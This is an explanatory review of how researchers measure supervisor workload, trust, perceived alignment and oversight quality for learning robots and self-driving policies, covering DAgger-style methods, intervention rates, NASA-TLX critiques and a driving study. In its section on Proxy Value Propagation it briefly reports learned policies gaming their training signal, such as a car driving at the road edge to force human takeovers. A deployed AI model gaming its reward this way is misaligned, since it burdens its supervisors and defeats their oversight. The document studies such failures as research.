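# Measuring the burden on people who supervise learning robots and autonomous vehicles, and how aligned they judge the machines to be

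## What supervisors of learning machines do, and what researchers measure

Many robots and self-driving vehicles learn their behaviour from data. The learned rule, called a policy, is usually a neural network that picks the next action from what the machine senses. While the policy is unreliable, and often long afterwards, a person supervises the machine by watching it, correcting it, answering its requests for help and taking control when it errs. Researchers in robotics and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) measure how much this work burdens the person, how much the person trusts the machine and how many of its errors the person catches. They also ask whether the person thinks the machine behaves as they wanted.

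In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) had five college students train a driving policy in simulation. All were licensed drivers who had played video games. After at least ten successful practice drives, each student drives the simulated car alone for an episode or two, through heavy traffic and past parked vehicles, and then lets the policy drive. If the car heads for a parked van, for example, the student presses a button, steers around the van and releases the button to let the policy resume driving. The software records the student's action and the one the policy proposed, and the policy learns from both during the session. The researchers encourage students to take over when the situation is dangerous, or when the car breaks traffic rules or does something they would not have done. The student stops within an hour and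 rates the policy from 1 to 5 on how well it complied with their intentions, how well it performed and how stressful it was to train.

Each takeover is an intervention. The intervention rate is the share of all time steps in which the human is in control. In one driving task, the human used a keyboard and was in control for about 14,600 of 40,000 steps, a rate of 0.37.

### Why the person is there

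The simplest way to teach a policy is to record an expert and train the policy to copy the recordings, which is called behavioural cloning. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain why the trained policy drifts from the expert's behaviour. The recordings cover only situations that the expert got into. A small mistake puts a car slightly off the expert's line, where the policy has less relevant data to copy, so another mistake becomes more likely. A policy that errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the expert's situations can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and 100 steps (twenty seconds of driving at five decisions a second), the worst case is 10 mistakes, compared with an expected 0.1 if mistakes did not compound.

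More recordings do not necessarily help. In a kart-racing game, Ross and colleagues found that a program trained to imitate a human expert fell off the track just as often after training on extra laps, because the laps were nearly alike and did not show how to recover.

In their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), the policy drives and the expert supplies the correct action for each situation it reaches. The policy then retrains on these answers and all the earlier data, and the process repeats. With one lap of training per round, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* (Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2022) surveys the field that grew from such methods and likewise attributes their robustness to the teacher giving feedback on the learner's own path.

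### Who decides when to step in

In plain DAgger, if the policy keeps control, the human expert turns a steering wheel that has no effect on the car, and so lacks the feedback people rely on to steer. If a weighted coin toss decides who has control at every step, the controls seem to lag and the expert's own driving changes. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) therefore lets the expert decide when to switch. The policy drives until the expert judges that the car has entered an unsafe situation. The expert then takes sole control, brings the car back to safety and returns control to the policy. Only the expert's actions during these recoveries enter the training data.

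In symbols, the combined system acts by

$$\pi(x) = g(x)\,\pi_H(x) + (1 - g(x))\,\pi_N(o),$$

where $\pi_H$ is the human, $\pi_N$ is the learning policy, $x$ is the full situation and $o$ is the part of it that the policy senses. The gate $g(x)$ equals 1 when the expert considers the situation unsafe and 0 otherwise. The equation treats $g$ as a fixed test. In practice $g$ is a person's attention and judgement, which can lapse, and Kelly and colleagues warn that the method does not suit tasks where the expert cannot spot danger and react quickly.

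In human-gated supervision, the person watches continuously and decides when to step in. HG-DAgger is the standard method, and researchers still compare new methods against it. In tests on a real car avoiding simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and one road departure, and the policy trained by behavioral cloning had one collision and six road departures. Kelly and colleagues call these on-vehicle data too limited for firm conclusions.

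Under human gating, the expert doesn't have to label every situation but must still watch the robot continuously. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) describes this watching as a significant burden, and as impractical where a few people must supervise many robots. It proposes robot gating instead, in which software in the robot determines when to call for help. ThriftyDAgger calls when the situation is novel (several versions of the policy disagree about what to do) or risky (the estimated chance of finishing the task is low). *Reward-DAgger* (2026) instead uses a model of task progress to trigger the call. Robot gating lets the supervisor do other work between calls, but the calls interrupt that work, and an error that triggers no call may go unseen. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) still divides the field into expert queries, robot-gated requests and human-gated takeovers.

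### Four quantities that studies run together

Researchers often use a falling count of interventions as evidence both that a machine needs less human effort and that it is better aligned. That count depends on at least four separate quantities.

| Quantity | Meaning | Self-rated measure | Behavioural measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction burden | Everything supervision costs the person: time, attention, physical effort, interruption, stress | Workload questionnaires, most often the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); single questions about stress | Number of interventions, time in control, score on a second task done alongside |
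| Trust | Willingness to rely on the machine when relying on it carries risk | Trust scales | How often the person follows the machine's advice or leaves it in control |
| Perceived alignment | The supervisor's own judgement of how well the machine's behaviour matches what he or she intends or values | Questions such as whether the car complied with one's intentions | How far the machine strays from the person's goal before a correction |
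| Oversight quality | How often, how quickly and how correctly the supervisor catches and repairs errors | Confidence in one's own interventions | Missed errors, needless interventions, reaction time, the machine's results afterwards |

A count of interventions is a poor guide even to burden. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) defines burden as $B = L \cdot C + D$, where $C$ is the number of switches of control in either direction, $L$ is the time each switch takes and $D$ is the number of actions the human performs. Ten takeovers of two actions each give a burden of $20L + 20$ time units, while two takeovers of ten actions each give $4L + 20$. If a switch takes five units, the burdens are 120 and 40, although the human performs twenty actions in both cases. The formula has no term for watching, which is reasonable for a robot-gated system, but in a human-gated one an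 hour of tense watching with no takeover would count as zero burden.

Trust ratings can be hard to interpret. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) used two established scales. One includes a question about the percentage of the time the robot was reliable, and the other includes a question about whether its movements made the person uneasy. A robot could be rated reliable and still make people uneasy. Questionnaires completed after a task may also miss changes in trust during it. Ratings also need not track performance. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) compared three strategies for a robot and found significant differences in trust, agreement with the robot, intention to rely on it and workload, but no significant difference in performance.

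Some learning methods combine the quantities by design. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an earlier method, Sirius, that treats each takeover both as a corrective example and as evidence about the person's trust. Peng and colleagues write that a lack of intervention indicates alignment with human preferences. Both interpretations assume that the supervisor saw the error and would have acted on it.

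### The person's share of the number

An intervention rate reflects both the machine and its supervisor. In *I3L* (2026), three people with different levels of experience each trained a robot arm to hang a mug, with the same number of attempts. Their cumulative intervention shares fell from 16.1% to 11.8%, from 34.6% to 19.9%, and from 16.4% to 14.7%. The second person's final share was still higher than the other two people's starting shares.

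Those operators' corrections also changed what their robots did next, so the figures mix the effects of the operator and the robot's policy. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by showing all 27 participants the same recorded runs of a robot exploring four simulated tunnels. Each participant could step in once per tunnel. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than experienced operators, who gave the robot time to free itself. Among the 19 who rated their confidence, novices averaged 7.0 out of 10 and experienced operators 6.8. But the area the robot covered after a novice stepped in did not differ significantly from the area it covered when left alone. Confidence was a poor proxy for oversight quality here, though the comparison is rough because only five participants counted as experienced.

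Because people differ this much, many studies use a within-subjects design, in which every participant tries every condition and researchers compare each person's scores across conditions. In *BlenDAgger* (2026), for instance, each participant corrected a robot with both a new method and HG-DAgger. Participants may be more practised and more tired when they use the later method, so researchers counterbalance the order (half the participants start with each method) or randomise it, as Peng and colleagues did.

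### What a low count can mean

In a hypothetical example, three supervisors each watch a learning car for an hour, and each log contains four interventions, down from twenty the week before.

Ana's car made four errors, and she intervened each time. Ben's car made twenty, but he was tired, noticed only four and intervened in those. Chloe's car also made twenty. She noticed them all but intervened in only four because she thought the car was now good enough to correct itself. All three logs therefore show four interventions. A replay with an independent count of errors would show that Ana missed no interventions and that Ben and Chloe missed sixteen each. Distinguishing Ben from Chloe would take other evidence, such as reaction times, a workload rating or a trust rating. Ben needs a break, whereas Chloe needs a more accurate picture of the car.

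Real supervisors also let errors pass, and not always for reasons like Ben's or Chloe's. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised a robot arm through 64 placements of coloured shapes. Without correction, the arm would have succeeded in 25% of trials for some participants and 75% for others. People withheld necessary corrections from the incompetent robot and gave unnecessary ones to the competent robot. The researchers had expected the opposite, with people missing necessary corrections to the competent robot because they trusted it. The effort of correcting three trials in four may partly explain the result. A low count of corrections can therefore also come from a machine that its supervisor has every reason to distrust.

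The timing of takeovers also makes them harder to interpret. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, analysed takeovers by eight people who supervised a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks. The quality of the robot's immediate action was nearly the same whether or not people intervened at that moment. Takeovers followed a stall or a drop in progress over a longer stretch. An uncorrected bad action is therefore weak evidence of approval, because the person may be waiting. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) builds this delay into training by having the expert act only after accumulated error crosses a threshold.

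Peng and colleagues give the problem a formal shape. They bound the discounted total of undesired actions during training by

$$\frac{\kappa + \epsilon\psi}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\psi$ is the intervention rate, $\epsilon$ now stands for the human's own error rate while in control, $\kappa$ limits how often an undesired action passes without intervention, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that gives later steps less weight. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.02 and the intervention rate falls from 0.30 to 0.10. If $\kappa$ stays at 0.001, the numerator falls from 0.007 to 0.003, which is good news. If the supervisor has meanwhile grown careless and $\kappa$ has risen to 0.02, the numerator is 0.022, about three times where it began.

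An ordinary log yields $\psi$ but not $\kappa$, because it does not record missed interventions. To measure misses, researchers need to know where the errors are, so Wang's and Jiang's teams planted failures in advance. Misses also affect what the machine learns. Peng and colleagues' method keeps the steps that nobody interrupted and treats them as behaviour the person accepts. They state that the method assumes the supervisor stays attentive throughout.

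### Training a policy and overseeing a finished one

The student in the simulator is training a policy, and each correction becomes data that changes how the machine behaves. A driver in a partly automated car, or a remote operator watching a delivery robot, usually oversees a finished policy. Intervening then deals with the immediate problem but doesn't teach the machine anything at the time. Kelly and colleagues' test car needed both kinds of supervisor at once, with one person training the policy through an auxiliary steering wheel and pedals while a separate safety driver monitored the vehicle.

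Trainers and overseers both have to notice a problem, judge whether the machine will recover, take control in time and give it back. The two jobs can also overlap, as with the warehouse robots Wang and colleagues have in mind, which keep learning from their co-workers' corrections after deployment. And when training succeeds, the trainer's job becomes the overseer's. By the final round of HG-DAgger training, the policy was avoiding unsafe situations without help, so Kelly and colleagues collected fewer corrections than planned, and the person at the wheel was mostly watching a car that seldom made mistakes.

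Studies of drivers and remote operators apply only partly to people who train machines. A trainer expects failures and works in short sessions, while a driver may spend months with a car that almost never fails. These studies are therefore a better guide to the late stages of training, when errors are rare, than to the first hour.

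## The NASA Task Load Index and how robot studies use it

Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center and San Jose State University developed the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) in the 1980s, largely with pilots in mind. After a task, a person rates six aspects of it, and the researcher combines the ratings into one number. Robot studies often use that number as evidence that a new method is easier on its supervisor.

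### How the index came about

Hart and Staveland (1988), in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, define workload as the burden a person incurs to reach a particular level of performance. Under this definition, two people who face identical task demands can have different workloads because their skills, strategies and expectations differ.

The developers first asked people in many occupations which of 19 factors they associated with workload. Hardly anyone dismissed any of the factors, and more than 60% considered at least 14 of them equivalent to workload. People evidently meant different things by the word, such as time pressure, their own effort, or how they felt afterwards. After further trials, the team settled on ten rating scales, one for overall workload and nine for its possible components. In 16 experiments, from simple mental tasks to simulated flight, 247 people produced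 3,461 sets of ratings.

Hart and Staveland then reduced the nine components to six. They dropped fatigue because it had little relation to the workload ratings, although few of the experiments were designed to cause fatigue. Stress correlated at 0.71 with frustration, so they dropped stress and kept frustration. They also dropped a scale for the type of activity, merged mental and physical effort into one scale, and split task difficulty into mental and physical demand.

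To test the result, six men performed 13 tasks, including a simulation of supervisory control. Faster and more crowded versions of that simulation cut the average score from about 700 to 200 and raised average workload from 47 to 73. Across all the tasks, the six ratings together accounted for 86% of the variance in a separate rating of overall workload. In another study, ratings of the same tasks four weeks apart correlated at 0.83. The index therefore responds to large changes in difficulty and gives fairly repeatable results. The 86% is weaker evidence, because the six ratings and the overall rating are both opinions from the same person. Hart and Staveland acknowledge that there is no objective standard for checking a workload rating.

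### From six ratings to one score

Each scale is a line with 20 equal intervals, which researchers score from 0 to 100 in steps of five. NASA's manual for the index adds a second stage. The person sees all 15 possible pairs of scale titles and picks from each pair the one that contributed more to the workload of the task. The number of times the person picks a scale, from 0 to 5, becomes its weight $w_i$. With $r_i$ as the rating on scale $i$, the overall score is

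$$W = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i r_i.$$

The simpler "raw" version skips the pairs and takes the plain mean, $R = \frac{1}{6}\sum r_i$.

Suppose a supervisor has just spent half an hour correcting a robot arm from a desk and gives these answers:

| Scale | What the person rates | Rating | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking, deciding, remembering and looking the task took | 80 | 5 | 400 |
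| Physical demand | How much pushing, pulling, turning and the like it took | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure the pace created | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Performance | How successful the person was, from good (0) to poor (100) | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | How hard the person had to work, mentally and physically, to perform at that level | 70 | 3 | 210 |
| Frustration | How insecure, discouraged, irritated or stressed the person felt | 50 | 2 | 100 |

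The products add up to 970, so the weighted score is 970/15 = 64.7. The ratings add up to 320, so the raw score is 320/6 = 53.3, more than eleven points lower. The weighted score is higher because mental demand, which has the highest rating, has a third of the weight, and physical demand has none. In the raw score, physical demand has a sixth of the weight even though the supervisor never picked it. For this reason, raw scores will tend to understate the workload of desk-based supervision.

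### The same name on different instruments

In teleoperation, where a person controls a robot remotely, the index is the usual measure of workload. *Breaking Down the Barriers* (Audonnet, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) describes how teams use it differently. One added up the six ratings, another ran a separate statistical test on each scale, and a third focused on selected scales. A fourth replaced the questionnaire with a single question about overall workload. In robot-gated learning, the ThriftyDAgger study used only two of the six scales.

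RoboTurk is a system for collecting the demonstrations from which robots learn. In *Scaling Robot Supervision to Hundreds of Hours with RoboTurk*, Mandlekar, Booher and colleagues (2019) had 54 people control robot arms remotely with smartphones. The participants searched a cluttered bin for objects, stacked cups and bowls into the tallest tower they could, and spread laundry flat. They operated the arm throughout and did not monitor a policy. After the study, each participant filled in the six 21-point NASA-TLX scales. The researchers averaged the ratings for each scale and added up the averages.

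| Mean rating | Object search | Tower stacking | Laundry layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 12.2 | 13.2 | 9.3 |
| Physical demand | 11.1 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Temporal demand | 6.0 | 12.2 | 7.9 |
| Performance | 6.3 | 12.4 | 7.1 |
| Effort | 10.8 | 14.2 | 10.3 |
| Frustration | 7.5 | 13.1 | 7.3 |
| Total | 53.9 | 76.9 | 51.5 |

Tower stacking has the highest rating on every scale. Some of its workload may have been self-imposed, since most people insisted on using all five minutes to build their tower. Object search and laundry layout have almost the same total, but object search was more mentally demanding and laundry layout involved more time pressure. Someone redesigning the controls would learn more from the separate ratings than from the totals.

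RoboTurk's tower score of 76.9 is out of a maximum of 120 if the 21 points run from 0 to 20, or 126 if they run from 1 to 21, so it represents a lower workload than 76.9 would under the standard scoring out of 100. Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, the tower score becomes 64 in the first case and 59 in the second, and the laundry score becomes 43 or 38. The conversion doesn't change the ranking of the three tasks, but comparing RoboTurk's unconverted 76.9 with another team's 65 on the standard scale would be meaningless.

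Each person filled out only one form, at the end, so the ratings also cannot show whether the work came to feel easier with experience. RoboTurk's logs show that people finished tasks faster as they gained experience, while their physical exertion, estimated from the phone's movement, stayed about the same.

Other studies use seven-point scales or ask about mental and physical effort separately, as Hart and Staveland did before they merged the two. Splitting effort changes the score even if the person's experience stays the same. If the supervisor in the worked example rated mental effort 80 and physical effort 20, the mean of the seven ratings would be 50 instead of 53.3. Shorter scales lose detail. Hart and Staveland recommend a fairly wide range of steps, citing advice that 10 to 20 is best. They warn that scales with fewer than six or seven steps are especially prone to distortion near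 the ends.

The performance scale is easy to misread because its good end is on the left and scores low, whereas people tend to associate a high number with success. A supervisor who thinks the session went very well may therefore mark 90 instead of 10, which adds 13.3 points to the raw score. A researcher who labels the scale from poor to good and forgets to reverse it before averaging makes the same error for every participant, so those who think they did better appear to have a higher workload.

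De Winter (2014) points out in *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX* that the developers knew about this confusion in 1986. NASA has distributed two versions of the index, one with scales running from "low" to "high" and one with scales running from "very low" to "very high". The rule in NASA's manual is to round a mark between two ticks upwards, and Taylor, in *Tipping the Scales*, lists inconsistent rounding among the criticisms of the index. These details matter mainly because studies handle them differently.

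Hart reviewed 550 studies in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (2006) and found that some had added, deleted or redefined scales. She considers fitting the questions to the task an excellent strategy, as long as researchers test the new instrument before they use it. She objects that researchers call the result NASA-TLX even when it has little in common with the original, which makes it hard to establish when the original works. She also thinks research is a long way from a useful "redline", a score above which workload is too high. A score of 65 therefore cannot show that a supervisor is overloaded. A difference between two conditions, with the same people and the same form, is easier to interpret.

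### What the weights add

The weights were meant to account for people's different ideas of workload. In the 16 early experiments, the weighted score varied less between people than a single overall rating did, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.39 compared with 0.48. Those weights came from a general questionnaire that people answered before the tasks. Hart and Staveland found that the weights did little to make the score more sensitive to changes in difficulty, so in the final version people choose from each pair after trying a specific task, with that task in mind. Hart's 2006 review nevertheless describes the weights as each person's own definition of workload, collected at the start of a study. Two teams could therefore collect different weights even if each followed an account by Hart, the index's main developer.

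*Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025), a review for researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), calls the weighting obsolete. It cites a 1991 analysis by the psychologist Thomas Nygren, who attributed the weighted score's smaller spread to averaging several ratings, not to the weights. Hart and Staveland's data partly support this. In the early experiments, a plain average had less spread than the single overall rating but more than the weighted score, so averaging accounted for some of the reduction and the weights for the rest.

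The pairwise choices also restrict the weights, because anyone who chooses consistently must produce 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The top scale then counts for exactly a third of the score and the bottom scale for nothing, however much or little the scales differ in importance. Scales can tie only if the choices are circular. In the worked example, time pressure and effort tie at 3, which could have happened if the supervisor picked time pressure over performance, performance over effort, and effort over time pressure. Hart and Staveland's own illustration has three scales tied at 3, so the choices in it are also inconsistent.

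Hart counted 29 studies that compared the raw and weighted versions. Some found the raw version more sensitive, some less and some equally so, and she concluded that "it seems you can take your pick". In an online experiment, *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) found that the full weighted procedure slightly increased the workload people reported, because it frustrated them and not because it took longer. It also found that the weights add a personal dimension to the data, and proposes a shorter way to collect them. The raw version is a sensible default for studies that only compare how easy two robots are to supervise. The weights are more useful when the researcher wants to know which demand people think contributed most to their workload.

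### Whether six unlike scales belong in one average

Three of the scales concern what the task demands, and the other three concern how the person responds to it. An average can hide opposite responses. Suppose two supervisors give the same ratings for demand and frustration. One works extremely hard (effort 90) and catches nearly every robot error (performance 10). The other gives up (effort 10) and lets most errors through (performance 90). Their raw scores are identical, so a study needs to report the separate ratings, not just the total, to distinguish them. De Winter reproduces a scheme by the human-factors researcher Peter Hancock in which higher workload with better performance suggests that the effort paid off, and lower workload with worse performance suggests that the operator has given up.

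Babaei and colleagues also object on theoretical grounds that the single score treats attention as one pool, whereas later theories describe several. A driver can listen to directions more easily than read them, because reading and driving both require the eyes. Two tasks with the same score may therefore differ greatly in how well a supervisor can do something else at the same time. The reviewers also object that the developers used at most six scales to keep the form short, and chose those that correlated best with workload ratings instead of deriving them from a theory.

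A related complaint is that the six scales correlate with one another. Hart answers that they all measure some aspect of the same underlying thing. That is a reasonable argument for averaging them, but scales that correlate in one set of tasks may not correlate in another. The HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires for human-robot interaction research, notes in *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025) that the 1986 manual reports neither a test of how the items group together nor a reliability figure such as Cronbach's alpha, which indicates how consistently items vary together. The repeat ratings in the 1988 chapter fill only part of that gap, because they show that scores are stable but not that the six items belong together.

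### Rating the task or rating oneself

A person's sense of success can affect the other ratings. Babaei and colleagues write that high workload can harm performance and that failure can make the work feel harder. If supervisors of an error-prone robot report a high workload, they may be reporting the effort of correcting it, their disappointment with the result, or both.

Matthews, De Winter and Hancock (2019), in *What do subjective workload scales really measure?*, compare workload ratings with ten performance measures from tasks that demanded sustained attention, with between 101 and 342 participants each. People with higher overall workload scores performed significantly worse on only four of the ten. Ratings on the performance item matched actual performance more often. On seven measures, people who thought they had done badly had in fact done worse. Even for this item, the correlations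 were at most 0.50 in size, so many people misjudged themselves.

Two of these experiments resemble robot and vehicle supervision. In one, 150 people ran a simulated surveillance mission with an unmanned ground vehicle. People with higher workload scores tended to detect fewer changes (a correlation of −0.23), but workload scores had almost no relation to how well people identified threats (−0.02). In the other, 173 people drove a simulator under tiring conditions. Workload scores were unrelated to how steadily they kept their lane (0.00) or how fast they reacted to a hazard (0.02), and the drivers' ratings of their own performance didn't significantly predict either measure.

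These correlations come from comparing different people, who may use the scale differently. Matthews and colleagues note that ratings may match behaviour more closely when researchers compare the same person at different moments, as one driving study did with ratings and steering movements. This is another reason to prefer within-subjects designs.

Memory adds further uncertainty, because most people fill in the form after the task. Workload varies from moment to moment, and Babaei and colleagues report that its peak, average and total over the session all influence the rating, in unknown proportions. An hour of calm watching with one frantic minute could therefore receive the same score as an hour of steady, moderate work, though a designer would respond to the two differently. NASA's manual suggests showing people a replay of the task and pausing it after each segment for a rating. In two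 simulations, one of a helicopter and one of supervisory control, such ratings correlated highly with ratings made during the task. Replays are therefore a good option for robot studies, which usually record the session anyway, but these results don't support ratings made from memory alone at the end of the day.

Babaei and colleagues cite evidence that Task Load Index ratings follow an S-shaped curve, so equal steps on the scale do not represent equal steps in workload. A score of 80, for example, does not mean a third more workload than a score of 60. Even people who did nothing but wait scored above zero, at 12.0 and 14.8 in two samples in the literature.

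### The case against the index, and its defenders

In a 2014 article, De Winter questioned how the index became dominant. He searched Google Scholar for 22 workload questionnaires in four-year periods. The number of documents mentioning NASA-TLX rose from 49 in 1985–1988 to 2,966 in 2009–2012, while the number mentioning its rival, the Subjective Workload Assessment Technique, rose only from 100 to 219. That technique has people rate three factors as low, medium or high. De Winter attributed the gap to a "Matthew effect", in which a popular questionnaire attracts more users because it is popular. Problems such as the confusing performance scale have persisted, and he found no sign that users were gradually improving the index.

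More broadly, De Winter argues that workload does not exist apart from the procedure that measures it, so the procedure is justified only if it predicts something useful. In robot supervision, that might be who will miss the next error. He does not reject the index outright, and its popularity alone is not evidence that its scores are wrong.

Babaei and colleagues also ran an experiment comparing NASA-TLX with the Multiple Resources Questionnaire on a task typical of HCI research. The Multiple Resources Questionnaire has 17 items covering specific mental processes, such as short-term memory and visual attention. The researchers found little evidence that the two questionnaires agreed or that either was sensitive enough to answer the questions HCI researchers care about. The disagreement doesn't show which questionnaire is at fault, and the task was not robot supervision. Even so, the result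 means that researchers who use NASA-TLX need to show that it works for their own task.

The replies to de Winter defend workload as a concept more than they defend the NASA-TLX. De Waard and Lewis-Evans (2014), in *Self-report scales alone cannot capture mental workload*, agree with him that workload is a practical tool and not a tangible thing. They disagree with him over whether a NASA-TLX score could become synonymous with workload, which they consider too simplistic, and ask researchers to measure performance and, if possible, bodily responses as well. Eichinger and Bengler (2014), in *Representations and operations*, found some of his conclusions interesting but premature. The dispute has since widened to the whole profession. *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025) accuses de Winter and a co-author of cherry-picking in a later critique of the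 field. It also argues that every measure of human experience has limitations, which is true but doesn't settle whether the NASA-TLX is good enough for a given study.

### Second tasks, hearts, pupils and brain waves

The main alternative to asking people about their workload is to measure how well they do a second task. A supervisor might watch a robot and also press a button whenever a tone sounds. If the button presses slow down, the robot is taking up more of the person's capacity. Unlike ratings, reaction times have a true zero, and they can reveal extra load while the person still catches every robot error. But the result depends on the second task. A tone competes less with watching than a visual signal does, so it may miss some of the visual load. A second task can also distract the supervisor from the robot.

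Bodily measures do not require an answer from the person, so researchers can record them continuously. Researchers commonly interpret a steadier heartbeat (low heart-rate variability) as a sign of high workload. They interpret stronger beta activity (fast brain waves) the same way, measuring it with an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording from electrodes on the scalp. Pupils widen with mental effort but also in dim light, so pupil size is harder to interpret in a moving car, where the light changes. Heart rate rises with physical exertion and anxiety as well as with concentration.

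Matthews and colleagues report that these measures often do not rise and fall together, as they would if they all reflected one underlying workload. In one study, self-ratings and measures from five physiological sensors were largely independent of one another. They also discuss four simulation studies, in settings including nuclear plant control and unmanned vehicles. Each increase in task demand raised self-rated workload and changed at least one bodily measure, but which measure changed depended on the task. In some cases harder work made the heartbeat more variable and beta activity weaker, changes usually interpreted as signs of lower workload. Other studies do find agreement, and the evidence is again stronger when researchers follow the same person over time.

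An EEG or heart monitor therefore measures something different from the questionnaire, rather than measuring the same thing more objectively. Matthews and colleagues suggest that self-ratings may reflect how well people feel they are coping, which is only loosely related to brain activity. These feelings matter because a supervisor who feels overwhelmed may stop watching closely or refuse to use the system, but they can't replace a count of missed errors.

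De Waard and Lewis-Evans argue that the measures need not correlate, because if they did, one would be enough. Suppose a supervisor catches every planted error with both of two robots, but with the second robot her effort rating rises from 40 to 70 and she responds more slowly to the tone. Judging by her error count alone, the robots would seem equally easy to supervise. Her effort rating and slower responses suggest that she is working harder with the second robot and may have little capacity left if a second problem arises.

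## Rating a driving agent while training it: compliance, performance and stress

The students who trained a simulated car for Peng and colleagues answered three questions about each of four training methods, including the researchers' own, Proxy Value Propagation (PVP). The researchers wrote these questions themselves rather than using the NASA-TLX. The software also logged how much of the driving the human did, so we can check whether people felt less stress with the methods that needed less of their driving.

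### How the car learns from a takeover

PVP trains a neural network to estimate a value $Q(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and the policy picks the action with the highest value. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, and these values predict a reward whose formula a programmer has to write. PVP has no such formula and derives its values from the human's takeovers. They are called "proxy" values because they stand in for the missing reward.

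At each step of a takeover, let $a_h$ be the student's action and $a_n$ the action that the policy proposed. Training pushes the value of the student's action towards +1 and the value of the overridden action towards −1, by minimising

$$J_{PV} = \mathbb{E}\left[(Q(s,a_h)-1)^2 + (Q(s,a_n)+1)^2\right]$$

over the takeover steps.

Steps that nobody interrupts get no label. Their values come from temporal-difference learning, a standard technique that works out the value of an action from the situation it leads to. The network also minimises

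$$J_{TD} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(Q(s,a)-\gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right)^2\right]$$

over all recorded steps, where $s'$ is the next situation and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, 0.99 in these experiments. If the best action at the start of a takeover has a value of 1, the step before it has a target of 0.99 and the step before that 0.98. A step one second earlier, at ten steps a second, has a target of about 0.90. The car therefore learns to prefer actions that lead to situations where it knows what the student would do. In a single trial without temporal-difference learning, the car's success rate on unfamiliar roads was 22%, compared with 86% for the full method.

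The −1 labels spread less easily because the formula uses the best action available in the next situation. An action that led to a takeover can therefore still get a high value if the student then rescued the car. An error that the student misses gets no −1, and its value depends on what happens next.

A more obvious design would give the policy a reward of +1 for each human action and −1 for each overridden one. Temporal-difference learning can't use the −1, because it needs the situation that followed each action, and an overridden action is never carried out. That leaves only the +1, which the car can earn by driving badly enough to keep the student in control. When Peng and colleagues tried this in a preliminary experiment, the policy learned nothing, however much the human helped.

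Takeovers become rarer as the car improves, so PVP draws half of each training batch from takeovers and half from uninterrupted driving. Without this balance, the car sometimes failed to learn to accelerate at the start of a drive, which the human had demonstrated several times but only for a moment each time. A later paper from the same group, *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025), criticises PVP for not explicitly keeping the policy close to human behaviour, which creates extra work for the human.

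### The other methods and the sessions

The students compared PVP with HG-DAgger, which learns only from the human's corrections, and with two other human-gated methods. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2020) introduced Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), which imitates both the human's and the robot's recorded actions but samples them in equal numbers, so that scarce takeovers count for more. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) introduced HACO, which assigns higher values to human actions than to the actions they override, penalises the policy for causing takeovers and encourages it to vary its actions at random. When Li and colleagues removed the penalty, the car learned to drive straight at the edge of the road, which forced the human to take over.

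The five students were between 20 and 30 years old. Each practised with every control device (keyboard, gamepad and steering wheel) and in every simulated environment, then took the methods, tasks and devices in a random order. A full session in MetaDrive, the main driving simulator, runs for 40,000 steps and takes about an hour, according to the code page of metadriverse, the project that hosts the software. Students rested for at least three hours between sessions. Anyone who tried all four methods in full sessions therefore needed about 13 hours, and had to remember how they had used the rating scale at the start.

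The three questions all use a scale from 1 to 5, and a higher score is always better:

| Item | What the student rates | Meaning of a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Whether the car's behaviour matches the student's intention | The car drives as the student would |
| Performance | Whether the car learns fast and does the task well | The student seldom has to teach it the same thing again |
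| Stress | How tiring or stressful the training is | The student feels relaxed |

A high score on the third item, "stress", means little stress. The table below gives the average ratings and their spread, along with two measures from MetaDrive: the published intervention rate when the human used a keyboard, and how often the trained car reached its destination on test roads without human help.

| | HG-DAgger | IWR | HACO | PVP |
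|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 3.0 ± 0.8 | 4.0 ± 0.8 | 3.0 ± 0.2 | 4.8 ± 0.5 |
| Performance | 2.2 ± 1.0 | 3.7 ± 0.9 | 3.3 ± 0.9 | 4.8 ± 0.5 |
| Stress (high = relaxed) | 3.2 ± 0.9 | 4.5 ± 0.5 | 2.3 ± 0.9 | 4.7 ± 0.6 |
| Intervention rate | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Success rate alone | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.86 |

PVP has the best figure in every row, but its lead over IWR on stress is only 0.2 points, less than half the spread of either rating.

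### HACO's lower intervention rate and higher stress

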